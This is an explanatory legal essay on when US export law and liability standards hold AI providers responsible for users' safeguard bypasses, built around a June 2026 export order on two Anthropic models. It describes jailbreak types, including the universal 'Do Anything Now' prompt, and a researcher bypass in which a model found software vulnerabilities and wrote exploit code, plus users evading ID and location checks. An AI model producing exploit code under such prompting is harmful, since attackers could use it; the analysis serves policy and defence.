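# Legal standards for holding AI providers responsible when users bypass safeguards

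## What is a safeguard bypass, and how could it be the provider's violation?

Companies that offer access to AI models, called providers, limit their use through measures called safeguards. Some safeguards restrict what the model will do, such as explaining how to build a bomb, which it should decline to do. Others apply to the customer, who may have to connect from a permitted country or show a passport before using certain functions. A safeguard bypass occurs when a user gets past one of these measures.

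When a user bypasses a safeguard, the user is the obvious wrongdoer, but the provider may also have broken the law. Some laws, especially export controls and economic sanctions, forbid certain technology and services from reaching certain people. A provider subject to such a law may violate it simply because a customer fooled it. In June 2026, the US government put export controls on two Anthropic models after a report of a bypass. This made it a practical question whether that rule is right for AI and how much a provider's precautions should count.

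### How providers limit their models

*Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a survey of practice among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, covers most of the safeguards in use. The most basic is refusal training. After its initial training on text, a model has broad abilities and no built-in tendency to refuse harmful requests. Developers then train it to imitate sample refusals and reward the answers preferred by human raters or by another AI system applying written principles. The model learns to refuse harmful requests but keeps the ability to fulfill them, so a user can still get an answer by rewording a request or changing its context. Developers can train against each trick as they find it, but too much of this training makes the model refuse ordinary medical questions.

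Classifiers, which are separate automated systems, back up the model's refusals. They read the user's requests, the model's answers or both, and stop the exchange when they detect forbidden material. Anthropic trains some of its classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules. The rules in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* allow help with college chemistry homework but prohibit help making Schedule 1 chemicals, the treaty category that includes nerve agents. Most requests are less clear-cut. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company therefore sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. A user who bypasses a safeguard can therefore end up with only harmless material that the provider had blocked as a precaution.

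Identity checks and location blocks apply to the customer. The procedure in Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie; an organization also supplies its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic asks for this only in a few situations, and even then the check may not establish the legally relevant fact. For example, Anthropic accepts a driver's license, which usually doesn't show nationality. When the June 2026 order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from its two models, the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and shut the models off for everyone.

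A location block can simply reject connections from certain countries, but providers have also had to consider ownership. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the company's ban to any organization more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in unsupported regions, wherever the organization operates. Enforcing such a ban requires ownership records as well as network addresses.

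Providers also monitor use after the fact. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* lists classifiers, blocklists and other automated tools that scan for signs of misuse and flag accounts or conversations for assessment, after which the company can revoke access. The Frontier Model Forum adds that stored logs let developers find patterns that the real-time filters missed, though this reduces users' privacy somewhat. Monitoring also has a legal effect, because a provider that searches its logs may learn of violations it would not otherwise have known about.

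### Two kinds of bypass

A jailbreak is a bypass achieved through prompting, in which a user adds or rearranges text so that the model answers a request it would otherwise refuse. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, distinguishes jailbreaks by how many requests they work for. An early ChatGPT jailbreak known as "Do Anything Now" was universal, meaning that a user could attach the same text to almost any forbidden request. A narrow jailbreak works for only one request or a few. Providers try to make their models more robust, meaning harder and more costly to jailbreak, but Anthropic considers complete robustness probably impossible.

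In the other kind of bypass, the user deceives the provider about who or where they are. A customer in a blocked country can appear to connect from somewhere else. A person whose account the provider has closed can open another under a new name. A company can buy access through a foreign subsidiary, which Anthropic acknowledged firms from restricted regions were doing. Osawa reported in *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* that businesses in China, including large technology firms, had been getting around Anthropic's restrictions before it began requiring photo identification from some customers.

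When someone the provider is not allowed to serve evades its access restrictions, the model may still work exactly as its developers intended. The user may ask it to tidy a spreadsheet, and the answer may be harmless, but the provider has served a prohibited recipient. If a permitted customer jailbreaks the model, the problem is instead the information it provides. Which kind of bypass matters to a regulator depends on whether the law restricts certain people, certain information, or only the combination.

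### Three legal questions

Any bypass can raise three questions that people easily confuse: whether the user broke the law, whether the provider owes a victim compensation, and whether the provider breached a duty to the state.

The user's position is often the simplest. OpenAI prohibits attempts to circumvent its safeguards, so a person who jailbreaks its models violates its terms and can lose their account, but jailbreaking alone is not a crime. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a paper on crimes that people commit through AI agents, treats the user who sets out to commit a crime, jailbreaking the agent if necessary, as the straightforward case. The case is harder when the agent also commits an unrelated crime that the user neither intended nor foresaw, because the user would not be liable for that crime.

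Export law has its own provisions for such users. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, controls exports with civil and military uses through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The part of the regulations on violations, BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures*, forbids any action taken with intent to evade the controls. It also forbids false statements to officials in connection with an export, whether made directly or through someone else. These provisions do not settle whether the company that the user deceived has also committed a violation.

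Compensation belongs to tort law, the law of private wrongs. After a homicide, for example, the state punishes the killer, while the family can sue the killer for damages over the same death (*Introduction to Tort Law*, a University of Iowa textbook chapter). Much of the recent American debate about AI liability concerns such suits. The CLAIM Act, a bill from Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make the developers and operators of AI agents both criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*).

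A compliance violation is a breach of a duty to the state, and a regulator can punish it even if nobody was harmed. In a March 2026 settlement, for example, TradeStation Securities, an online brokerage in Florida, agreed to pay more than $1.1 million over 481 apparent violations of US sanctions. The law firm Willkie's *Florida-based brokerage firm reaches $1.1 million settlement with OFAC* (2026) reports that failures in TradeStation's compliance controls had led it to provide investment services to customers in Iran, Syria and Crimea over about a year. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury agency that enforces economic sanctions, did not need to show that a customer had lost money or that a trade had injured anyone, because its case was that TradeStation had served people in places where it was not allowed to.

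An AI provider could be in the same position, and in that sense a user's bypass could be the provider's own violation. Tort law still matters here because it is where lawmakers and judges have worked out most of the ideas about when a company should be held responsible for an event it did not want.

### Outcomes and conduct

Before choosing a standard, a lawmaker has to decide whether the provider's duty concerns outcomes or conduct. An outcome rule forbids a result, such as a barred person receiving restricted help. A conduct rule requires the provider to test its model, monitor use and repair faults. A provider that does these things badly breaks the rule, whether or not anybody bypasses the safeguards.

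The export regulations contain both kinds of rule. Their central prohibition, in BIS's text, bars any person from engaging in a transaction contrary to the rules, and it mentions neither knowledge nor intent. The duty to keep records is a conduct rule, which a company can break even if all its exports were lawful. Other provisions do require a state of mind. Dealing in an illegally exported item is a violation if the dealer knows of the illegality, and criminal punishment requires willfulness, so the omission from the central prohibition looks deliberate. A neighboring clause forbids anyone to "permit" a prohibited act. That word plainly covers a company that discovers a bypass and lets it continue, and on a broad reading it might also cover one that merely failed to prevent it.

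To enforce an outcome rule against an AI provider, a regulator has to establish where the user was and what the model supplied, which may be difficult when the user has tried to hide. For a conduct rule, the important evidence is in the provider's own test results, logs and repair history.

### Strict liability, negligence and the safe harbor

Strict liability is responsibility for an outcome regardless of the care taken. A common example is the owner of a tiger, who is liable for any injuries it causes, however good the cage. Kahn (2026) used that example in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* to explain the doctrine, which by October 2026 had become an active proposal for the AI industry. Canadian courts call this "absolute liability" for regulatory offenses, and use "strict liability" for offenses that a defendant can answer by proving reasonable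 care.

Negligence is responsibility only when reasonable care was not taken. American lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden *B* is smaller than the probability of the loss *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose that extra jailbreak testing would cost a provider $50,000 and cut the chance of a $20 million loss by one percentage point. The testing would avoid $200,000 in expected losses, so a provider that skips it has been negligent. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on tracing legal fault in AI systems, applies the same reasoning to jailbreaks. Failing to look for them through rigorous adversarial testing, or to patch those found, would be strong evidence that a developer breached its duty of care, as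 would using safeguards that users easily get around when sturdier ones were feasible. The formula is harder to apply to a compliance violation that hurts nobody, because someone has to estimate *L* when there is no victim and perhaps no visible loss.

A due-diligence safe harbor protects a provider from some or all liability if it took steps that the law specified in advance. The provider's care also matters under negligence, but there a court or regulator decides after the event what a reasonable provider would have done. To use the safe harbor, the provider would normally have to prove that it took the specified steps. If it cannot, it loses the special protection but is not automatically liable. Its liability then depends on the underlying rule, which might be strict liability or negligence.

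### One bypass under each standard

Imagine a subscriber who lives in an embargoed country that the provider does not serve. The subscriber hides this by connecting through a server in another country and giving a false address. The subscriber then asks the model for technical help that the law forbids the provider to give to anyone in the embargoed country. The model refuses at first, but the subscriber jailbreaks it and gets the help. The provider had tested the model for jailbreaks before release, and it blocks this one within two days of discovering it. As far as anyone knows, the help has injured nobody.

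The subscriber has broken the provider's terms and quite possibly the law. No victim has come forward to claim compensation, so the remaining question is whether the provider breached a duty to the state.

Under strict liability, the provider violated the law when the help reached the subscriber. Testing beforehand and repairs afterward do not change that, though they may persuade a regulator to ask for a smaller penalty. If the law bars all services to the embargoed country, the provider was in violation from the subscriber's first harmless question, even without the jailbreak.

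Deciding whether the provider was negligent requires a closer look at the care it took. Testing before release and a two-day repair both count in its favor, though a test that missed a well-known technique would count for much less. These facts concern only the safeguard against jailbreaks, and the provider was also responsible for the one that restricted access by location. If the subscriber's payment details pointed to the embargoed country and nobody checked, the provider might be negligent about location even if it had been careful about jailbreaks, and its fast repair would not make up for that earlier lapse.

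Under a safe harbor, a provider's protection depends on which steps the safe harbor requires. If it required providers to test before release, screen for location and repair known gaps within a week, a provider that had done all three would be protected. If it also required them to report serious bypasses to the regulator, the same provider could lose its protection by fixing one without reporting it.

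In a variation on these facts, the provider never tested its model, but the subscriber's jailbreak failed and no restricted help reached anyone. The provider would not be liable under a strict outcome rule or for negligence, a tort that requires an injury. Although the provider was merely lucky, a regulator could act against it only under a conduct rule that made the failure to test a violation in itself.

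## Does US export law cover an AI model whose safeguards were bypassed?

No court has decided whether US export law covers an AI model whose safeguards were bypassed. For 18 days in June 2026, the US Commerce Department acted as though it did, imposing controls on two Anthropic models, but it lifted them before a judge could rule. The department's legal position is open to serious doubt, and how much depends on whether the alleged export was the model, access to the model, or the text it produced.

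### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was released to the general public with the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever put on a model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity program. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled human experts. A user who bypassed all of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards would presumably have access to much the same abilities.

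Researchers at Amazon bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. They used a particular way of prompting the model to get it to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report within days of the model's release. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the episode, cites press reports that a US company had taken its concerns to senior officials.

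On June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter, a notice telling one company that it needs a license for specified exports. The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a license for any export of either model, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world. US export law can treat the release of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export," so the requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the country.

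Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic could not distinguish them from foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone that day. It left its other models running. The UK's AI Security Institute, a leading tester of frontier models, lost access while it was evaluating the two models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

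The Commerce Department sends is-informed letters fairly regularly, but usually with a much narrower scope than the June letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes the typical case, in which the department privately tells an American maker of chips or chipmaking equipment that it needs a license to deal with particular parties in China. A broader public restriction often follows. These letters are useful because they let officials stop a risky sale before working out a general rule. The June letter also went to a single seller, but it covered all of that seller's foreign customers, a breadth Just Security called unprecedented.

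### Two accounts of the bypass

The administration's public complaint was about Anthropic's behavior. Two days after the letter, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in addressing vulnerabilities, which had damaged the government's trust. On this account, Anthropic's reaction to the bypass triggered the controls more than the bypass itself did. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to pull Fable 5 voluntarily and that chief executive Dario Amodei had resisted.

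Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, dealt mainly with the bypass. It described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company said that the flaws found this way were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, its British counterpart and several outside organizations had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were reason enough to recall a model, no frontier provider could release any model.

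Anthropic's later tests support the company's position on how severe the bypass was. It gave the exploit task from Amazon's report to at least eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them produced the same demonstration. The technique therefore seems to have given attackers only what was already widely available. However, Anthropic has a stake in the results of its tests, and the government has published neither the letter nor its evidence. Anthropic's first statement also mentioned only the discovery of vulnerabilities, and the company did not mention the code for exploiting one of them until its June 30 account.

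The charge of recklessness is harder to assess because the officials who made it released so little information. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. If so, the company would have found it difficult to fix the problem quickly, although by then it had reviewed a report that it believed was the government's source. Both accounts could be largely true, because the flaw could have been trivial and Anthropic could still have responded badly to it.

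### How the models came back

Lutnick first eased the restrictions on June 26, in a second letter that exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. According to Bove, more than 100 US companies and federal agencies could then use that model. Fable 5 remained unavailable. The model with weaker safeguards returned first, presumably because the government could identify everyone who would be using it.

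On the same day, OpenAI announced a restricted launch of its own. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. The government thus got a similar result just by asking. OpenAI called the limit a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases.

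The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier to recognize the behavior in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also stops harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers those instead. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the new safeguards and the earlier ones, whose failure had prompted the order, and judged both extraordinarily strong.

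Anthropic also committed to giving designated government partners early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to assigning technical staff to work with the government's evaluators. It will notify officials of significant jailbreaks and share its fixes so that they can test them independently. It also promised computing power for government research and began drafting a common scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Anthropic presents all this as an extension of existing cooperation, but it was in a weak bargaining position because the government had just taken its newest models off the market. Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

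### Nobody charged Anthropic with a violation

An is-informed letter requires the company that receives it to get a license for the listed exports from then on. It does not accuse the company of a violation, which occurs only if the company later makes one of those exports without a license. Just Security points out that no export restriction applied to these models before June 12. Anthropic therefore could not have breached the new requirement by releasing a model that Amazon's researchers were able to jailbreak. Once the requirement existed, Anthropic complied by shutting the models off.

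BIS does not appear to have charged the company with anything afterward either. Neither Anthropic's announcement of the lifting nor Bove's report of it mentions a charge, penalty or settlement, and Mayer Brown describes only the license requirement and the exemptions. Regulators can investigate quietly, so a case could conceivably still emerge, but it is hard to see which export it would concern.

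Anthropic nevertheless lost the entire market for Mythos 5 for two weeks, and for Fable 5 for somewhat longer, because of a safeguard bypass. In one respect this was harsher than strict liability, under which a regulator still has to show that the forbidden outcome occurred. Researchers at an American company carried out the only bypass described publicly, and no official has said that a foreign adversary obtained anything. The government acted on a risk, as licensing systems allow, and never had to decide whether Anthropic had been careless.

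The letter created a new way for Anthropic to break the law. Suppose the company had kept Fable 5 running for anyone who could show an American passport. A foreign user with a borrowed passport would have received an unlicensed export, even if the user asked only for a recipe. Whether BIS would have blamed Anthropic for being deceived depends on the fault standards in export enforcement. An American who jailbroke the model would not have caused an export violation unless the results went to a foreigner. The government issued the letter because of a jailbreak, but under it Anthropic would have faced more legal risk from users who evaded identity checks than from users who jailbroke the model.

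### The two authorities in the letter

The Commerce Department cited one provision of a statute and one of a regulation. The statutory provision, section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, authorizes the department to put interim controls on "emerging or foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. It is meant for new technologies that the existing control lists do not yet cover. A powerful new cyber model is at least the kind of technology Congress might have had in mind.

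The other provision, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, allows BIS to tell a company that it needs a license for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be diverted to a military-intelligence use or user in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that BIS had some factual basis for seeing such a risk, given what the models could reportedly do. A tool that finds unknown vulnerabilities and writes working exploits would be useful to a Chinese intelligence service.

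These provisions do not easily support an order covering every foreigner. The military-intelligence provision is tied to particular countries, and a nurse in Portugal who uses Fable 5 to plan her shifts has no evident connection to any of them. The government could reply that spies sign up under false names, so any foreign account might belong to one. But that reasoning would turn a rule about specific exports into a general one, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds. The provision on emerging technologies seems a better fit for a worldwide control because it is not limited to a few countries.

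Both provisions also apply only to things that export law can control. The ECRA provision covers technologies, and the EAR provision covers "items subject to the EAR." If a customer who types a question into Fable 5 receives neither, the provisions do not apply, even if there is a real risk of espionage.

### The model as the export

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, is a good test case. It used Fable 5 to build and run its platform, and its software team includes Canadians who work from Canada. If one of them asks the model to correct a few lines of code for a court calendar, has Anthropic exported anything to Canada?

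An export has occurred if the model itself is controlled technology and the developer has in some sense received it. The EAR defines technology as information "required" for the development, production or use of an item, while ECRA's definition says "necessary". Both definitions need an item, and Mayer Brown notes that the letter never named one. Software for breaking into computers would be a natural candidate, but people have long written such software without Fable 5, and Anthropic's tests suggest that they could have produced the exploit in Amazon's report with much weaker models. It is therefore a stretch to call a general-purpose model "required" for such software.

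The EAR's definition of technology mentions "models" among the forms it can take. But the word has been there since at least 1996, long before AI models of this kind existed, so it is weak support for the government.

BIS had come closer to controlling models in January 2025, when its AI Diffusion Rule extended export controls to certain model weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run a model. A company that sends a file of weights abroad has plainly transferred something. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Enforcing it would not have settled Legion's case, because Fable 5's weights stay on the provider's servers while the Canadian developer sends questions and gets answers. The government can say that the developer received the model only if it treats using the model as receiving it.

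### Remote access as the export

According to Mayer Brown, the department's June letter treated access through an API, the interface by which a customer's software sends requests to a model, as a "release" that export law controls. On that view, every question from a foreigner needs a license, including the Canadian developer's calendar question.

For years BIS had told companies otherwise. In a January 2009 advisory opinion, a written answer to a question about how the rules apply, it concluded that providing computing capacity through grid or cloud computing was not subject to the EAR. It took a similar position on remote access in 2011 and reaffirmed its view in 2014. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, a company exported software if it sent the code abroad or offered it there for download.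 Letting foreigners use software kept on an American server was not an export, as long as they could not download it and did not receive any code, license key or controlled technology.

Legion's Canadian developer seems to be on the safe side of that line. The developer cannot download Fable 5 and receives none of its keys or code. The corrected lines for the calendar are code, but they are the software's output rather than a copy of it, and no export control covers court calendars.

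The government can argue that the opinions were about rented computing power and conventional software, and that BIS wrote them when no program on a server could do the work of an expert hacker. A foreign intelligence service that can query such a model at will has little need for its weights. BIS can also change its position, since an advisory opinion is only its own reading of the rules. But companies had relied on these opinions for more than a decade, and all three were still on the BIS website when the June letter went out. Abandoning them in an unpublished letter to one company is a poor way to change the law for everyone else. Any firm with a cloud-based AI product and foreign users could be in the same position if BIS applied the same reasoning again.

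The Remote Access Security Act, still pending in Congress on June 30, 2026, would amend ECRA to give BIS express authority to regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that legislators think BIS currently lacks this authority. That inference is reasonable but not decisive, because legislators sometimes propose a bill merely to remove doubt, and a bill that has not passed shows only its supporters' opinion. The advisory opinions are better evidence because they give the agency's own view of its powers.

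Even under the bill, the government would have to show that the item accessed remotely is itself controlled, so remote access to an uncontrolled model would still not be subject to export controls.

### The output as the export

Mayer Brown also offers a narrower reading of the letter, in which BIS was concerned with the offensive material the models could produce and did not claim jurisdiction over AI models in general. On this reading, the export is the model's answer, so the Canadian developer's calendar code needs no license. If a foreign user gets the model to produce controlled technical information, the provider has arguably exported that information, much as if an engineer had emailed it to the user.

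The theory that the law controls a model's output fits the older law best. BIS could adopt it without contradicting the advisory opinions, which exempted remote use only where the user received no controlled technology. It is also the only theory under which a jailbreak affects whether an export occurred. If the law controls the model or access to it, a provider needs a license for each foreign user whether or not the safeguards work. If the law controls the output, a safeguard that blocks controlled information prevents the violation, and a user who bypasses it may cause one.

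On the facts of June 2026, though, the output theory barely helps the government. The government would have to identify something controlled in what Fable 5 wrote for Amazon's researchers, and a foreign person who received it. The few minor vulnerabilities were already known and are unlikely to be controlled. The exploit code is only slightly more likely to be, since eight other models could reproduce it. The theory also would not justify requiring a license for the whole model, because nearly everything Fable 5 writes for foreigners is as harmless as the calendar code.

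Applying export controls to individual answers would also be awkward. An ordinary exporter can look up its product on the control list before shipping it, but an AI provider cannot classify an answer before the model generates it, or have a lawyer read each one before the customer does. In practice, the provider would have to rely on automated classifiers, which miss some controlled answers and flag some that are not controlled.

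BIS could control certain models in a more conventional way. Mayer Brown suggests that the agency identify the technical characteristics that concern it and publish a control in 0Y521, a holding category on the control list. Developers would then know in advance which models need a license. A published control would identify the controlled item, but it would not answer the question about remote access.

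### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

On June 23, Legion sued the federal government in Washington, DC, asking a judge to vacate the order, and said it would also seek an injunction against enforcement during the case. Anthropic was not a party to the suit. Legion, whose Canadian developers had been cut off, described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential." It argued that frontier AI was advancing so quickly that competitive ground lost during a suspension could not be regained.

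Besides claiming harm, Legion argued that the directive exceeded the government's authority under ECRA and other law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). A judge who took up that argument would probably have had to decide whether ECRA covers Fable 5 or access to it.

No judge ruled on the question. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case once it regained access. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), from the firm that represented Legion, quotes Legion's lawyer as saying that the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process." She was speaking for her client, but the problem she describes is real, because an order can do most of its damage in two weeks, less time than a court usually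 needs to decide whether it was lawful. Anthropic, which had the most to lose, complied and negotiated instead of suing. The Commerce Department remains free to make the same claim about another provider's model.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) returned to remote access in November 2026 with a regulation, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It is an interim final rule, meaning that it took effect on publication, November 19, while the public still has 60 days to comment. The rule concerns access to computing power. Companies in China cannot freely buy the most advanced American AI chips, but they have been able to rent time on the same chips in a third country. Under the earlier advisory opinions, the data center renting out the chips was not exporting anything.

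Under the new rule, anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they have "knowledge" that the chips are going to a data center that will supply a significant volume of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS will review applications case by case. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to suggest products or posts, are exempt.

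Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for a significant volume as 12 million units of total processing performance. For one chip, this measure is roughly its top speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to some 760 of them:

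12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

An operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading a customer's work over several sites, because BIS counts linked data centers together. If a data center bought its chips for permitted customers and later starts supplying large amounts of computing power to a Chinese-owned company, its owner or operator needs a license at that point. Data centers that were already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions."

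Data centers, foreign chip factories and chip exporters have to investigate their customers thoroughly, mainly to find any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries. Checking only a billing address would miss a Singapore subsidiary of a company in Shenzhen, for example. BIS license conditions for certain chip exports to China, published in the Federal Register, had already required the recipient to use rigorous "Know Your Customer" procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely.

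The same rule also adds a license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that intermediaries will divert them. Chips destined for US-headquartered companies are exempt if whoever exports or transfers them meets reporting requirements. BIS also warns that governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter controls.

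The rule governs who can use the chips, so a data center could comply fully while hosting a model with no safeguards. If a Chinese company hides its ownership to rent chips, it has evaded an identity check, and the operator may have to explain how that happened. The rule does not cover jailbreaks, such as a French student bypassing the safeguards of a model that runs on the same chips.

The rule could still affect some AI providers. It applies to computing power supplied "to or for" the listed companies, directly or indirectly. A provider that runs its own model in an overseas data center for a large Chinese-owned customer might be supplying computing power "for" that customer. The customer receives only answers, but producing them may take hundreds of chips. The rule doesn't seem to cover a model running on chips that never left the United States, because the license is still for exporting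 or transferring the chips.

That design also lets BIS avoid the hardest question from June, whether remote access is itself an export. BIS instead attached a condition about future remote use to the export of a physical product, which it has controlled for years. The Wiley Rein alert concludes that the rule considerably narrows the old exemption for remote access but does not, on its face, fully overturn BIS's earlier position. Morrison Foerster adds that BIS also made contestable assertions about the legal status of earlier data center arrangements, so that status may still be disputed.

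The rule removed a control on AI models themselves. BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and with it 4E091, the classification that the Diffusion Rule had created for model weights. Anthropic and its competitors therefore cannot use that entry to find out whether BIS considers a model too dangerous to offer abroad, and after the next serious jailbreak they might again find out from a letter.

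## When does export law blame a company for its customers' evasion?

US export law allows the government to penalize a company for a transaction that the company did not know was illegal. In recent published cases, though, the penalized companies had usually ignored information they already held, or their controls were missing or broken. The wording of the law therefore puts an AI provider deceived by a user at greater risk of a penalty than enforcement so far suggests.

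The law recognizes three levels of fault. Most civil violations require none, some require "knowledge," which BIS defines broadly, and crimes require willfulness.

### Liability without fault

In August 1985, Iran Air ordered three American-made signal generators, which are electronic test equipment, from Fluke Germany. In its purchase order, the airline asked for delivery to Frankfurt airport, for forwarding to Tehran. Fluke Germany had none in stock, so the American manufacturer supplied them through a Dutch affiliate. The invoices between the Fluke companies carried a warning that US law prohibited diverting the goods from Germany, but the invoice to Iran Air did not. The airline shipped the generators to Iran a few days after receiving them, without the required US license.

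Five years later, the Commerce Department charged Iran Air with causing an illegal reexport. An administrative law judge, who hears cases within the agency, dismissed the charge because the department had not shown that the airline knew it was breaking the law. The judge added that even under the department's reading of the law, the mistakes deserved only a warning. A senior department official overruled the judge, imposed the maximum penalty of $100,000 and suspended the airline's export privileges.

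Iran Air appealed, and in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993) the D.C. Circuit, in an opinion by Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, upheld the department's view that it could impose civil penalties without proving knowledge. The rule against causing a violation had once covered only people who did so "knowingly," but the department had deleted that word in 1980. The statute then in force made knowing violations a crime and willful ones a more serious crime, while its section on civil penalties mentioned no state of mind. The court told the department to reconsider the size of the penalty and give reasons for it, so the airline's lack of knowledge could presumably still reduce the amount.

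The decision is a weaker precedent than it appears. The court held only that the department's reading of the statute was reasonable, which at the time was enough for an agency to win. The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024, but left in place earlier decisions that relied on it. Congress has also replaced the statute with ECRA.

The D.C. Circuit has nevertheless relied on *Iran Air* under the new act. FedEx argued that the department had exceeded its powers by holding companies strictly liable for aiding violations. The legal news site JD Supra reports that the court disagreed, partly because ECRA tells the department to set standards for civil penalties based on factors such as the violator's culpability. The court took this to mean that Congress had let the department decide what level of fault to require. FedEx's case was difficult because it had to show that the department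 had clearly departed from the statute.

An AI provider's position is closer to FedEx's than to Iran Air's. Iran Air chose the goods and the destination, while FedEx carries what its customers pack. A carrier handles too many parcels to open them all, and a provider answers too many questions for its staff to check each one.

### What counts as knowledge

Some violations do require knowledge. For example, a company may not sell, finance or service an item if it knows that someone has already broken the export rules in connection with that item. But a company need not be certain to have knowledge, because BIS defines knowledge of a circumstance to include "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence." Officials can infer that awareness from evidence that someone consciously disregarded known facts or willfully avoided learning them. The same definition covers "reason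 to know." NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a law school blog, calls high probability an equal alternative to actual knowledge.

This test is still more demanding than negligence. A careless company that never suspects anything may lack knowledge even if a sensible competitor would have been suspicious. BIS's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) would have moved the test closer to negligence by adding a "reasonable person" standard and replacing "high probability" with "more likely than not." It would also have offered exporters a safe harbor. The current definition still refers to a high probability, so the proposed test is evidently not in force. BIS's current guidance on knowledge contains no safe harbor.

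That guidance explains how a company can acquire knowledge from suspicious circumstances, which BIS calls red flags. One of its examples is a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. If there are no red flags, an exporter can generally rely on what the customer says and has no duty to investigate further. If there is a red flag, the exporter must ask about it. An exporter that goes ahead without a satisfactory explanation risks a finding that it had knowledge.

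BIS also warns companies not to "self-blind," for instance by telling salespeople to discourage customers from mentioning where a product will end up. Such a policy does not protect the company and usually counts against it when BIS sets the penalty. Its lawyers' ignorance may not excuse a company either, because BIS can attribute one employee's knowledge to the whole firm. BIS takes a similar approach to banks, which usually know less than exporters about the goods they finance. According to the law firm MassPoint, a bank cannot rely on a customer's assurances if it has reason to know they are false.

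A warning from outside a company may be enough to establish that it knew of a violation. GW Thompson Law describes a case in which another company notified a camera seller, Unisol, that its sales were illegal. BIS concluded from the notice that Unisol had knowledge, although the charging letter did not address whether anyone at Unisol had read the notice. On that reasoning, an AI provider might be found to have knowledge because a security researcher emailed it a warning, even if nobody opened the email.

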